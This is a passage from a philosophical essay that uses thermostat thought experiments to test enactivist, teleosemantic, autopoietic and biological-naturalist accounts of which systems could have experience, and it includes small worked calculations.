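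In *Truly Enactive Emotion*, Hutto keeps nearly all of this account but denies that the states have content. He thinks teleosemantics establishes that certain features of the world reliably cause a state, that the state tends to produce certain effects, and that selection favoured it because of both. These conditions give the state the function of guiding responses. To have content, it would also need the function of presenting things as being a certain way, and Hutto finds nothing in the conditions that would provide this. He calls his modified theory teleosemiotics. On this theory, the drinker's sadness occurs without the kind of event it was set up to respond to, but it doesn't falsely represent that there has been a loss.

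A history of selection adds a direction and a standard of success to mere covariance. Abramova and Villalobos (2015) point out in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content* that covariance is symmetrical, so if a state of a frog's brain carries information about flies, then flies carry information about the frog's brain. But the frog is directed at the fly and not the other way round, because its ancestors survived by responding to flies. That history also means the frog fails when it snaps at a pellet. Mann and Pain argue that Hutto and Myin underestimate teleosemantics, which can also explain how states come to be true or false, so the same history might reintroduce content.

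### Ratcliffe's smoke alarm

A factory-made thermostat meets the first two of Hutto's conditions. Cold reliably closes its switch, and the closed switch turns on the heater. It doesn't seem to meet the third, since its function comes only from its designers. Requiring the third condition therefore looks like a simple way for a radical enactivist to exclude the thermostat.

Hutto could have used this reply against what he calls the "thermostat objection". The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe had objected that Prinz's theory sets such low standards that it applies to smoke alarms as well as people, and so can't tell us much about emotional experience. Hutto admits that removing content from the theory seems to make the problem worse. He answers, without appealing to a history of selection, that thermostats lack even basic mentality "if we go by Thompson's criteria", because they are not living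 systems that create themselves.

Those criteria come from Evan Thompson's version of enactivism. Thompson counts an interaction as cognitive if sensing guides action, action affects what the system senses next, and this keeps the system viable. A thermostat fails only the viability requirement. It isn't surprising that Hutto borrows these criteria, since Hutto (2011), in *Philosophy of mind’s new lease on life*, stresses how close his modified teleosemantics is to Thompson's view. But borrowing them makes his explicit reply depend on life rather than selection.

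Hutto adds that people, simpler organisms and thermostats are set off by different things and respond in different ways. That is true, but it still counts a thermostat among the things that are set up to be set off. These differences explain why any experience a thermostat had would be unlike ours, but not why it would have none.

The line between design and selection is also less sharp than the simple reply requires. Manufacturers copy designs that keep rooms comfortable and abandon the rest. Today's thermostats contain a certain kind of switch partly because earlier switches of that kind worked. Anyone who denies that this is a history of selection has to explain why selection by customers doesn't count.

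### Is directedness enough?

Hutto and Myin don't think the right kind of history is enough for experience, even if only organisms have it. In *Radicalizing Enactivism*, they write that certain organisms are directed at situations that bear on their interests, and that their responses are "also phenomenally charged" only "in some cases". A bacterium that swims towards sucrose can therefore be directed at it without feeling anything. Ratcliffe's example is the pupil, which reliably widens in dim light and has an appropriate evolutionary history. Defenders of teleosemantics require more than this to call a state a representation, but the example shows how many of our naturally selected responses happen without our experiencing them.

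An activity might still need the right history to be an experience, just as a mark on paper needs the right history to be a signature, but this doesn't fit what Hutto says about experience. He identifies an emotion's phenomenal character with an organism's activity, and says that what set the creature up to respond as it does is "a different matter". He concludes that directedness and experience don't reduce to each other, though he denies that they are entirely dissociated. On this account, the difference between a designer and natural selection bears on what a system is directed at, but gives us no reason to think that one system feels something and the other doesn't.

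Abramova and Villalobos doubt that selection explains even directedness. They first argue that responding to some things and not others is too common to mark where directedness begins. Water mixes with wine but not with oil, and a candle flame keeps itself going through selective exchange with the surrounding air. Hutto can easily answer that no ancestors of the flame were selected for burning.

Their other argument is harder to answer. A pendulum returns to the centre when pushed to either side, and a medieval scientist might have said that it seeks the centre. We now explain its movement by gravity. Abramova and Villalobos think that organisms, too, only appear to have goals, and that the appearance is stronger because organisms are more complex. A thermostat keeps one variable stable, while a greenhouse may keep three or four. An animal keeps many stable at once, each affecting the others,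 and has mechanisms that change its behaviour when a vital variable such as hydration leaves its normal range. They think that saying the animal aims at water is like saying the sun goes round the earth, because each describes an appearance we can explain and not how the system works.

A defender of teleosemiotics can answer that, whatever an observer thinks, the frog's ancestors really did eat flies, and those that caught more had more offspring. But this is a fact about the ancestors. If being directed at flies consists in having such ancestors, it isn't a further process in the frog, and it is even less clear how it could affect what the frog feels.

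### A thermostat bred by an algorithm

Suppose an engineer uses an algorithm to choose a thermostat's thresholds. The algorithm starts with a hundred random pairs and tries each in a simulation of the room described earlier. It keeps the best pairs, copies them with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. A good pair keeps the room close to 20 °C without starting the heater so often that it wears out.

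Let the thresholds lie w degrees below and w degrees above 20 °C, with 5 °C outside. The temperature is then wrong by w/2 degrees on average. Since it changes by about 1.5 °C per hour, the heater starts about 3/(8w) times per hour. If the engineer treats one start per hour as being as bad as an average error of a third of a degree, the total penalty is

w/2 + 1/(8w)

This is lowest when w = 0.5, so the algorithm will tend to settle on thresholds of 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C, the same as those of our original thermostat. The engineer can now build two physically identical devices, one whose thresholds a designer chose and one whose thresholds came from many rounds of selection.

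If natural selection "or some similar process" can provide a function, it is hard to exclude the process that produced the evolved thermostat without adding a new condition. The engineer decided what would count as success, but shepherds also decided which dogs to breed from, and sheepdogs are no less directed at sheep as a result. So the evolved thermostat is directed at the room's temperature, and its factory-made twin either isn't or owes its directedness to its designer.

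The claim that history alone gives one thermostat directedness and not the other is odd but acceptable, since a banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in where they came from. It is very hard to believe that history alone gives one of them experience, because we could swap the two without changing anything that happens in the room or in the wiring. And if experience requires a history of selection, the evolved thermostat has one, so a radical enactivist who thinks that it feels nothing needs some other reason.

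### A thermostat that learns its household's habits

A different thermostat starts with no schedule. For two weeks, the people in the house turn it up to 20 °C when they get up at 6.30, and it records this. After that, it starts heating early so that the room is at 20 °C by 6.30. If the room has cooled to 18 °C overnight and it is 5 °C outside, warming it takes 10 ln(17/15) hours, or about 75 minutes, so the thermostat learns to switch on the heater at 5.15. When the timing is wrong, someone turns the dial and the thermostat adjusts. It keeps the resulting response because that response worked.

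Hutto and Myin can't dismiss this history just because it took place within one device's lifetime. When they endorse Cao's account of how evolution coordinates a neuron's activity with the outside world, they add that "evolution" must include individual development and learning. They need this addition because people and dogs respond to many things their ancestors never encountered.

Myin has given up the contrast they might draw between a thermostat that only stores data and an animal that really learns. In a comment on one of their posts, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson describes young songbirds that listen to an adult's song, may wait months before they sing, and then slowly correct their singing until it matches. A bird deafened in the meantime never learns to match it. Thomson concludes that the bird must have stored a representation of the song. Myin replies that the earlier encounter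 changed the structure of the bird's brain in ways that affect how it later learns to sing. He sees no need to mention stored information, and calls this "specificity without specification", a phrase he credits to Ludger van Dijk. The same description fits the thermostat, whose encounters with the household changed its circuits and so its later behaviour.

A more promising difference is that a songbird benefits from learning the right song, while the thermostat's learning benefits only the people who want a warm kitchen. One could therefore require that learning serve the learner's own interests. Whether this excludes the thermostat depends on what counts as an interest.

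### What is an interest?

Tom Froese (2014), who reviewed *Radicalizing Enactivism* from the standpoint of autopoietic enactivism, complains that Hutto and Myin never explain this. They repeatedly describe a basic mind as an organism's interest-driven and skilful interaction with the world, but don't say what makes something an organism, an interest or a skill. He also observes that they write about simple robots and insects almost interchangeably. For autopoietic enactivists, only living beings have basic minds, so a robot lacks one even if artificial evolution selected its behaviour.

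Froese also argues that past selection can't explain how an organism manages to respond now, because only its present processes can do that. This weakens the case for making a history of selection or learning a requirement for experience. If experience is something an organism is doing at the moment, we would expect what makes it an experience to be happening at the moment too. The argument leaves teleosemiotics intact as an account of why frogs snap at flies, since Hutto and Myin accept that theories based on selection explain why organisms respond as they do, not how.

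Froese also asks how a creature could pursue its interests without a basic sense of concern. Hutto and Myin need this to be possible, since they allow for basic minds that feel nothing. They could define an interest as whatever helped the creature's ancestors survive and reproduce. That would exclude the learning thermostat, but every selected response would then count as serving an interest, including the widening of a pupil.

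Hutto and Myin come closest to an answer in a later post about *Evolving Enactivism*, where they consider the worry that directedness without content is just a stimulus-response mechanism. Drawing on Fulda's work on bacteria, they reply that "living, adaptive agents" can be neither slavish responders nor creatures that represent the world. This excludes an ordinary thermostat because it is neither living nor adaptive, but they don't explain either term there. Thompson finds the book's definition of adaptivity imprecise. He also notes that enactivists have long argued that selection can't account for the norms of living things, and that Hutto and Myin don't consider these arguments. Froese's questions were therefore still largely unanswered four years later.

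### Swampman

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson's body and by coincidence turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home and greets Davidson's friends. Davidson denied that it could recognise them, because it had never met them. It also has no ancestors and has never learned anything.

According to teleosemiotics, Swampman isn't directed at anything when he first reaches for a glass of water, because nothing selected the movement and he has never practised it. If experience also required a history of selection or learning, there would be nothing it is like for him to drink the water or to burn his hand on a stove. The requirement is only a necessary condition, so it can't show that anything has experience. It would exclude Swampman and leave the evolved thermostat and the learning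 thermostat as candidates, which is the reverse of what most people would expect.

The verdict also conflicts with what radical enactivists say about experience. If experience is identical to concrete activity, Swampman has it, because his activity is the same as Davidson's would have been. Hutto and Myin also concede that experience might depend on the brain alone. If it does, Swampman again has experience, because his brain is like Davidson's. He would then have experience without being directed at anything. This is surprising for Hutto, who denies that experience and directedness are entirely dissociated, but it follows if directedness depends on the past and experience doesn't.

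Sleep makes the Swampman case more awkward for radical enactivists. Myin and Degenaar, whom Froese quotes, explain dreams and experience during paralysis by a person's attunement to earlier interactions. Suppose that Swampman comes into existence asleep, with his brain in the state of someone dreaming about a tomato. He isn't interacting with a tomato and never has. A radical enactivist can deny that he is dreaming, even though his body is no different from a dreamer's. Or they can say that attunement is a present condition, which Swampman has acquired by accident. In that case, past interactions explain how most of us came to have experiences, but aren't required for having them.

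Perhaps we shouldn't give much weight to such an unlikely event. A theory on which hearts have the function of pumping blood because of their evolutionary history doesn't need to account for a heart that appears by chance. We also can't settle the matter by asking Swampman, because although he would insist that the stove hurt, on a strict historical theory his words don't mean anything yet.

Still, the requirement has strange results even after Swampman's first day. He soon starts to learn, keeping some responses because they succeed. If that gives him the necessary history, his experience must begin at some point during the week, although his brain and behaviour change no more than Davidson's would have. A heart's function could begin this way without anyone noticing, because the heart pumps just as well before and after, but it is much harder to accept that a burn could start to hurt this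 way.

One could keep biological function but define it without reference to the past. In *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, Nanay (2014) proposes replacing the historical concept of function, which he describes as universally accepted among teleosemanticists. If a part's function depended on what it now does for the system it belongs to, Swampman's heart and eyes would have functions from the start. But a thermostat's switch also does something for its heating system, so we would have to explain why parts can do well or badly for a person but not for a heating system.

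## Requiring a living, self-maintaining body

A person's heart supplies the rest of the body with blood, and the rest of the body feeds and repairs the heart. A switch does something for a heating system too, but no heating system makes or repairs its own switches. Autopoietic enactivists think this is why things can go well or badly for a person but not for a heating system. Swampman poses no problem for this view because it depends on what a body is doing now, and he breathes, digests and heals from his first minute.

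Radical enactivists have some grounds for using this idea. Hutto relied on it when he denied that thermostats have even basic minds, and Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, count Hutto and Myin among those who accept the autopoietic strand's emphasis on life to some extent. But "being alive" is too vague to be a requirement for experience. Enactivists have divided it into several conditions, and a thermostat seems to fail all of them.

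### From self-production to sense-making

The oldest condition is autopoiesis. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, finds two requirements in the original definition by Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana. The system's processes must keep regenerating the network that produces its parts, and they must mark the system off from its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane provides the conditions the reactions need to continue. The cell constantly replaces its material while its organisation stays the same. Our thermostat changes the temperature, but it doesn't produce its own sensor, switch or casing, or repair a contact that wears out.

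Operational closure is a more general version of the same circularity. Van Es (2021) explains how to test for it in a chapter of *Tools for Thought* written with Michael Kirchhoff. We list the processes in a system and draw an arrow from one to another whenever the first helps to keep the second going. A network is closed if every process in it has an arrow from another member and an arrow to another member. In a cell, metabolism supplies what the membrane needs, and the membrane lets the cell control what enters and leaves, which brings in the matter and energy that sustain both. There is also an arrow from the surroundings into this network, but there needn't be one back, so the surroundings are outside it. A thermostat has no such network of processes that make and maintain its parts, because a factory made them all.

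Precariousness means that these processes would run down without the network, even if the physical conditions were otherwise the same. According to *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023), Di Paolo and Thompson call a system autonomous only if it has both closure and precariousness. According to *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), precariousness matters because it makes preserving the system's identity an activity rather than an inert property. A thermostat can still work after a year unplugged in a drawer, but a bacterium whose chemistry stopped at room temperature would decay. Laboratories can revive bacteria years after freezing them, but this isn't a counterexample, because the cold also stops the decay and so the conditions aren't otherwise the same.

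Closure and precariousness don't require a system to respond to its surroundings. Thompson describes simple chemical bubbles whose membranes help to produce themselves. The bubbles satisfy the original definition of autopoiesis but have no metabolism and don't regulate themselves. In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed a further condition, adaptivity, to exclude such cases from life. An adaptive system distinguishes conditions that bring it closer to falling apart from those that take it further away, and acts on the difference. A thermostat distinguishes warm from cold, but not temperatures that are safe for it from those that would destroy it. It would respond to a house fire as it does to a warm afternoon, by turning the heater off.

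Enactivists say that a system meeting all these conditions engages in *sense-making*. It responds to things as good or bad by a standard that comes from its own need to maintain itself. Sucrose is food for a bacterium in this sense. A temperature of 20 °C is good for the people in the house but neither good nor bad for the thermostat.

### How a bacterium finds food

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction rather than steering towards food. As Schlicht and Starzak explain, drawing on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, one mechanism registers current conditions and another keeps a record of conditions a moment ago. If the concentration of a nutrient is rising, the bacterium keeps swimming. If it is falling, the bacterium tumbles until it happens to find a better direction.

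A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose a bacterium in a narrow tube swims at v = 20 micrometres per second, and each tumble leaves it equally likely to face either way. It swims for an average of t₁ = 2 seconds when the concentration is rising and t₂ = 1 second when it is falling. If we ignore the time it spends tumbling, its average speed towards the food is

v(t₁ − t₂)/(t₁ + t₂)

or about 7 micrometres per second. So the bacterium makes progress at a third of its swimming speed, although it can't tell where the food is and chooses its directions at random.

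An engineer could build a toy boat that finds warm water by the same method, using a thermometer, a short memory and a motor. The boat would compare present readings with recent ones, as the bacterium does, but finding warm water wouldn't help to build or repair the boat. The bacterium uses what it finds to rebuild itself, including the parts with which it senses and swims, so it meets the conditions for sense-making and the boat doesn't. This constraint concerns how the behaviour contributes to the system's survival, regardless of the method of search.

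The constraint also allows Block's patient to have experience. Someone who can barely see or move may need a ventilator and a feeding tube, but their body still turns food into living tissue. Requiring life therefore doesn't exclude the patient, as many requirements about movement and perception do. But the requirement is so weak that gut bacteria also meet it, so anyone who combines it with the general premise of the thermostat argument must accept that a human gut contains trillions of experiencers.

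Schlicht and Starzak accept a milder version of this result. They use "cognition" as an umbrella term for what cognitive scientists study, such as memory, perception and signalling, and are willing to apply it to single cells and plants. But they warn against tying it too closely to life. Autopoietic enactivists trace directedness towards the world to basic metabolism, and if all directedness is cognitive, cognitive science will have the same subject matter as biology. Schlicht and Starzak prefer Moreno and colleagues' proposal that cognition requires processes that find and improve the conditions metabolism needs. Under this proposal, the bacterium's memory is still cognitive, even though metabolism alone is not.

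Their conclusion is about cognition and directedness. They recognise that whether a bacterium is "cognitive" depends partly on how we decide to use the word. But our choice of words doesn't affect whether there is anything it is like to be a bacterium.

### Pebbles, flames and the heating cycle

A requirement of self-maintenance would be useless if everything that lasts met it. This worry arises for the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of what it takes for a system to persist. The theory separates a system from its surroundings by a Markov blanket, a set of states through which the two influence each other. Once we know the state of the blanket, we learn nothing more about the outside by knowing what is inside. But a pebble in a river also has a Markov blanket, its surface, and the mathematics then describes the pebble as if it were drawing inferences about the water.

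van Es and Kirchhoff use operational closure to separate pebbles from organisms. They list four processes that shape a pebble: the flow of the water, the presence of other hard stones, the pebble's movement along the river and its abrasion. The flow moves the pebble, and all three of the other processes contribute to its abrasion. But abrasion doesn't keep any of the others going, and nothing on the list sustains the flow or the other stones. The arrows never form a loop, so the pebble isn't operationally closed. It isn't precarious either, since it would last longer if the river dried up. *A Matter of Time* (2026) also puts closure first. A cell produces and repairs its membrane, whereas a Markov blanket is part of a statistical model and can't explain why certain processes belong to one living thing.

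The pebble is an easy case because none of these processes keeps it in existence. A candle flame is harder because its heat melts and vaporises wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. Each process would stop without the others. Schlicht and Starzak quote Thompson's answer that a flame maintains itself but doesn't produce itself, whereas a cell does so by making an active boundary that regulates its exchanges with its surroundings.

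The thermostat raises the same problem if we consider its activity instead of its parts. The heater turning on and off keeps the temperature rising and falling, which keeps the switch flipping, which keeps the heater turning on and off. If we cut the wire to the heater, the room cools to 5 °C, the switch stays closed, and all three processes stop. So if any repeated activity counts as a process, the heating cycle is operationally closed and precarious. Its need for outside electricity doesn't rule this out, because a cell also needs outside nutrients.

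This cycle even has limits beyond which it can't continue. The heater can make the room at most 30 degrees warmer than the air outside. If it is colder than −9.5 °C outside, the room never reaches 20.5 °C and the heater stays on. If it is warmer than 19.5 °C outside, the heater stays off. An ordinary thermostat does nothing special as it approaches these limits, so it isn't adaptive. But if it could switch on a second heater whenever the first had been running more than 90 per cent of the time, which would happen at about −7 °C outside, it would respond to a threat to its own cycle and keep the cycle going.

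Few people will think the second heater brings the thermostat closer to having experience. The natural reply is that the processes must produce the system's parts, as metabolism does. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) reports that Froese and Ziemke draw a distinction of this kind between the *behavioural* autonomy of a dishwasher on a timer and the *constitutive* autonomy of a living thing. It also reports that Mossio and colleagues have expressed a closed organisation in a formal language for computation and see no obstacle in principle to simulating one. A thermostat with a microchip could run such a simulation while controlling the heating. To exclude this thermostat, enactivists have to require physical self-production, as Thompson does when he defines life.

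That requirement excludes the pebble, the flame and both versions of the thermostat. But enactivists introduced the broader notion of autonomy to cover more than cells, and Thompson notes that it may apply to immune systems and insect colonies, which we don't think of as sentient individuals. The narrower requirement avoids these cases but needs its own justification. If experience is activity, as radical enactivists believe, it isn't obvious why a system must make its own parts to have experience, rather than just keep its own activity going.

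### From value to feeling

Thompson asks whether the enactive account of life provides that justification. By "sentience" he means the capacity to have feelings, which may be pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral. He reconstructs an argument for *biopsychism*, the view that all organisms are sentient. On this argument, autonomy and adaptivity are enough for sense-making, and a living cell is the simplest molecular example of both. Sense-making involves attraction and repulsion, along with corresponding positive and negative feelings, so every living thing has feelings.

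Thompson doubts the step from sense-making to feelings. We can say that a bacterium responds to sugar as something good for it without implying that anything feels good to it. And if we can explain why it swims and tumbles without mentioning feelings, its behaviour gives us no reason to suppose it has any. Thompson finds the same gap in the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that even a single cell has a kind of concern for its own existence, and in a later paper by Varela and Andreas Weber that builds on Jonas. Both accounts explain why a cell would have purposes, but not why having purposes would feel like anything.

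Arthur Reber and František Baluška try to close the gap with biological evidence. They argue that without feeling, behaviour could only be fixed and reflex-like, so the earliest organisms wouldn't have coped with a changing environment. Thompson asks why flexible behaviour should need feeling. Reber and Baluška also point out that anaesthetics which make people unconscious stop plants and some single-celled organisms from responding. But anaesthetics affect cells in many ways, so a cell that stops responding needn't have lost any feeling.

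Thompson is equally unconvinced by the case for restricting feeling to animals. He argued for such a restriction in 2007 but no longer finds his reasons compelling. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka observe that people evaluate stimuli and coordinate movements unconsciously, so a bacterium presumably could too. Thompson replies that our unconscious adjustments take place in conscious beings and may depend on those beings' consciousness. The reply also weakens Ratcliffe's example of the pupil, because a pupil is part of a conscious animal and not a whole organism.

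Ginsburg and Jablonka make a more positive suggestion, that one type of learning would reveal consciousness. An animal capable of it has an open-ended ability to link new combinations of stimuli, even across gaps in time, and to revise the value it gives them. Most vertebrates seem to have this ability, as do some molluscs and insects. But even if the ability could show that an animal is conscious, an organism without it might be conscious too, and no one has direct evidence that the ability requires consciousness. Thompson sees the problem as circular, because we need a tested theory of consciousness to find out which organisms feel, but we need to know which organisms feel to test such a theory.

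Whether people think bacteria feel seems to depend on how they see them. To Godfrey-Smith, feeling doesn't seem to be part of what bacteria do. Thompson, who remembers the biologist Lynn Margulis showing him films of microbes, readily sees it there. Thompson concludes that neither side has a decisive argument. He also describes Jonas's argument that we can recognise something as alive only because we are alive and feel it ourselves, which entitles us to extend feeling to all life. But he says this argument concerns what makes life intelligible to us and doesn't answer scientific questions about bacteria.

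If we don't know why self-production would bring feeling with it, we also have little reason to think that feeling is impossible without self-production. Thompson's article explicitly leaves open whether things other than organisms could be sentient, so it offers no argument that a thermostat isn't. A radical enactivist can still adopt the requirement because it gives the expected verdict on thermostats, but could adopt many other constraints for the same reason.

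Self-production does help determine where an experiencer begins and ends. An ion channel or a switch doesn't produce itself, so neither is a candidate for experience, and a cell's own activity fixes its boundary in a way that a heating system's doesn't. But if every self-producing system has experience, a person's liver cells have it too. Reber and Baluška accept this and suggest that the cells' sentience combines to produce the person's. Thompson compares this with Leibniz's idea that the roar of the sea combines the sounds of many waves, each too faint to notice alone. Radical enactivists who reject this view will need a further condition to explain why the whole animal has experience and its cells don't.

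### Is life part of what experience is?

One could give up the claim that all living things have experience and still hold that life is an essential part of experience. Degenaar and O'Regan reserve the name "autopoietic enactivism" for this view and reject it. They think experience depends on a system's perceptual abilities, whether or not the system is alive, and they illustrate this with a battery-powered robot.

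They also have arguments that don't depend on such a robot. Enactivists generally agree that an exact duplicate of a conscious person would be conscious, and surely so would a duplicate whose toenails didn't grow. Some life processes therefore make no difference to experience, and an autopoietic enactivist has to explain why the others do. Degenaar and O'Regan also see no good reason to deny that an animal has experience if a drug prevents it from developing new perceptual abilities, as long as it keeps responding to its environment.

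We can extend their reasoning to self-production. Suppose a drug stopped a person's body from making new parts for ten minutes but left its energy supply intact. The person would presumably still see the tomato in front of them. An autopoietic enactivist could answer that the body is still the kind of system that makes itself, and would soon fall apart if self-production stopped for good. This seems right, but it implies that experience doesn't depend on self-production happening at the time, which makes it harder to maintain that self-production is part of the experience.

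The autopoietic enactivist's case begins with Thompson's 2007 argument, reported by Degenaar and O'Regan, that a guided missile has no genuine mastery of its sensorimotor dependencies because it doesn't produce and maintain itself. On this view, we attribute the mastery to it. This answers a question Hutto raised about O'Regan and Noë's broken missile, which only someone who knew its purpose could call broken. A bacterium that keeps swimming away from food starves, and we don't need to know a designer's purpose to see that something has gone wrong. Self-production can therefore explain why success and failure belong to the organism itself, but not why they would feel like anything.

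Thompson also argues that experience involves a self to whom things appear, and that being a self requires autonomy. Degenaar and O'Regan reply that even if this is true, autonomy may not require metabolism. They cite Di Paolo and Hiroyuki Iizuka, who suggest that an artificial system might be autonomous without being fully autopoietic. Di Paolo had earlier proposed giving robots the means to acquire habits, so that they would have a way of life to preserve. If enactivists accept such systems, their requirement concerns how a system's activities sustain one another rather than whether its body is alive, and a critic can again ask whether the heating cycle meets it.

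Another reason for requiring life is that we care about what we perceive. Degenaar and O'Regan think they can explain at least some of this caring through perception and action. A thirsty person who sees a glass of water is inclined to drink it, and this inclination may be part of how the glass looks to them. Degenaar and O'Regan admit they have no worked-out theory of such feelings. Thirst is an awkward example for them, since a body gets thirsty because it needs water to stay alive. They could answer that a robot low on charge might be drawn to a socket in a similar way, but the two sides disagree about whether the socket would then matter to the robot.

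Degenaar and O'Regan's most pointed objection concerns what they call the "living dead", imaginary systems with all our behavioural and sensing abilities but no self-production. Anyone who makes self-production part of experience must either deny that such systems are possible or accept that something could do and say everything we do without experiencing anything. Degenaar and O'Regan consider the second option nonsensical. But the living dead are less extreme than the usual philosophical zombie, which is physically identical to a conscious person. Because they differ from us physically, an autopoietic enactivist can deny them experience and still hold that experience is a natural process. However, we could then no longer tell whether something has experience just by observing what it does and says.

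### Seth's case for life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth accepts that consequence in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a 2025 article for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He defends a form of *biological naturalism*, the idea that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He uses "conscious" in Nagel's sense and assumes that which systems are conscious doesn't depend on how people talk, so he can't accept Degenaar and O'Regan's argument from how we learn to use words such as "conscious".

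Seth first challenges the expectation that machines will become conscious as they become more intelligent. He attributes it partly to our habit of treating human traits as special and then seeing them in other things. When a machine uses language, for instance, we readily assume that it is conscious too, because language and consciousness go together in us. But intelligence concerns what a system can do, and a system could in principle act intelligently without experiencing anything.

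Seth next questions computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. In the standard theory of computation, which goes back to Alan Turing, a computation is a series of steps that transform symbols according to rules. The order matters, but the time the steps take doesn't. Seth suggests that brains may also depend on precise timing, continuous electromagnetic fields and chemicals that spread freely between neurons. Some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, also require particular material properties. If consciousness does too, running the right program alone won't produce it. Seth presents this as a reason for doubt and doesn't claim that conscious artefacts are impossible. He thinks they become more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, and he doesn't insist that life must be based on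 carbon.

Seth and the autopoietic enactivists agree that life matters. The enactivists argue that the organisation of living things already involves a basic form of mind, which leads Thompson to ask whether bacteria have feelings. Seth claims only that life is necessary for consciousness. He can therefore deny that thermostats are conscious without accepting that bacteria are, but he needs something else to explain which living things are conscious. He also holds that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. A radical enactivist couldn't accept that theory if a guess can be correct or incorrect.

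Seth's doubts about computation don't help to exclude the thermostat either. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a two-metal strip bends as the room cools and closes the switch, because one metal shrinks more than the other. The strip bends continuously, its timing affects the room, and it works only because of the metals it is made of. A computer could simulate all this without warming the room. A mechanical thermostat therefore isn't merely running a program, and Seth's only ground for denying that it is conscious is that it isn't alive.

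## Requiring a particular inner organisation

Being alive can't explain why someone has experience at one moment and not at another. A person in dreamless sleep is just as alive as when they have a nightmare an hour later, and they aren't doing much in their surroundings at either time. The difference must lie mostly in what is happening inside them. So one could require an experiencer to have a particular inner organisation, and researchers have proposed several. An engineer can build a simple version of each into a thermostat to check whether it seems to make a difference.

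### Dreams and sensory deprivation

In *Is Consciousness Embodied?*, Prinz examines the view that conscious experience depends on interaction with one's surroundings. On the causal version, the processes behind an experience happen in the head but couldn't happen without steady interaction with the world. On the constitutive version, the surroundings are part of the experience. Either version can be strong, meaning that there could be no experience without interaction, or weak, meaning only that interaction affects what the experience is like.

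Prinz rejects both strong versions because of dreams, hallucinations and sensory deprivation. People who float in a tank with their eyes, ears and chemical senses cut off report visual hallucinations. They still interact with the world, since they breathe and can presumably feel the water, but this interaction doesn't seem to determine what they see.

Radical enactivists can answer, as Myin and colleagues do, that such experiences re-enact earlier perceptions. This may explain how someone became able to dream of a tomato, but not why they are dreaming of one at four in the morning and weren't at three. Their past encounters with tomatoes are the same at both times, so the explanation has to include a change in the sleeper.

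Prinz also uses hallucinations against the weak constitutive version. People often mistake hallucinations for reality, so he thinks it overwhelmingly likely that some are just like ordinary perceptions. If the surroundings are not part of such a hallucination, they are probably not part of the matching perception either. This argument is less convincing, because a dreamer may be fooled only because sleep weakens judgement, and two experiences could seem alike without consisting of the same things, as a wax apple can look like a real one.

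The best argument Prinz can find for including the surroundings starts from how much detail we seem to see at once. In experiments on change blindness, people look at two pictures in a row and often fail to notice that a parrot has changed colour or that an aircraft engine has disappeared. Noë concludes that the brain holds little detail, which suggests that the richness of experience comes from the world. Prinz replies that the brain may take in the details without comparing them from one moment to the next. In one study he cites, letters that people hadn't noticed changing still influenced how they later completed distorted letters. In another, people did well above chance when asked about objects whose disappearance they had missed. Prinz calls these traces representations. A radical enactivist could describe them as changes in the brain that affect later responses, but would have to accept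 that much of the detail has lasting effects inside the perceiver.

We can also cut a thermostat off from its room by replacing its sensor with a recording of last week's temperatures. Its switch would keep flipping, but hardly anyone would say that the thermostat was dreaming. If dreaming depends on inner organisation, the thermostat presumably lacks the right kind.

### A thermostat that hesitates

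Schetselaar, in *Consciousness as the dissipation of information*, defines consciousness as "inactionable perception", meaning perception that can't lead to action. Most of what we perceive in a dream, for example, never leads to any movement. He starts from three features that philosophers have traditionally ascribed to experience: we can't put into words exactly what it is like, we can't compare it with other people's, and we can't analyse it into parts. He thinks all three hold because our concepts can't divide up an experience. Concepts arise from communication, so we can't communicate what we can't conceptualise. Any action can communicate something and all communication requires action, so he infers that states which can't lead to communication are the same as states which can't lead to action.

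This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. I may be unable to describe the exact shade of a wall but still pick out the matching paint. If picking the paint communicates the shade, the experience isn't incommunicable. If it doesn't, an incommunicable experience has led to an action. Schetselaar could reply that the information that guides my choice isn't the information I experience, but we would need a separate reason to believe that.

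His proposed mechanism is more interesting than this argument for it. He regards perceiving and acting as one process that turns highly variable stimulation into a small set of stable actions. A concept, in his sense, is a region of possible brain states that links many patterns of stimulation to a plan for one kind of action. To deal with a new pattern, the brain predicts it and widens the region. This increases the region's entropy, a measure of how many possibilities are open and how evenly they are spread. To act, the brain has to narrow the possibilities again.

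A creature that responds to every disturbance immediately turns all its information into action. In a creature that has a choice and holds back, the widening outpaces the narrowing, and some of the information never becomes specific enough to produce behaviour. Schetselaar compares this remainder to energy that has dissipated and become less useful, and identifies it with conscious experience. On this view, what we experience is behaviour we could produce but haven't. This fits dreamers and Block's nearly blind and nearly paralysed patient, who can act on very little of what they perceive.

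We can make the thermostat hesitate by letting it control a blind and a fan as well as the heater. It now has four options: heat, open the blind, start the fan or do nothing. Suppose that it gives each option i a probability pᵢ of being the best response. The entropy of its options, in bits, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If all four options are equally likely, H is 2 bits. The thermostat takes more readings until one option reaches 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. H has then fallen to about 0.24 bits, and the device acts. Until then, it is processing readings that haven't led to action.

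This hesitation doesn't make the device seem any more like an experiencer. Even the original thermostat has a similar gap between sensing and acting, because its sensor responds to every small change between 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C while its switch stays where it is. A wall thermometer responds to temperature and never acts. Since information that leads to no action is so common, Schetselaar's definition excludes simple devices only if they don't really perceive.

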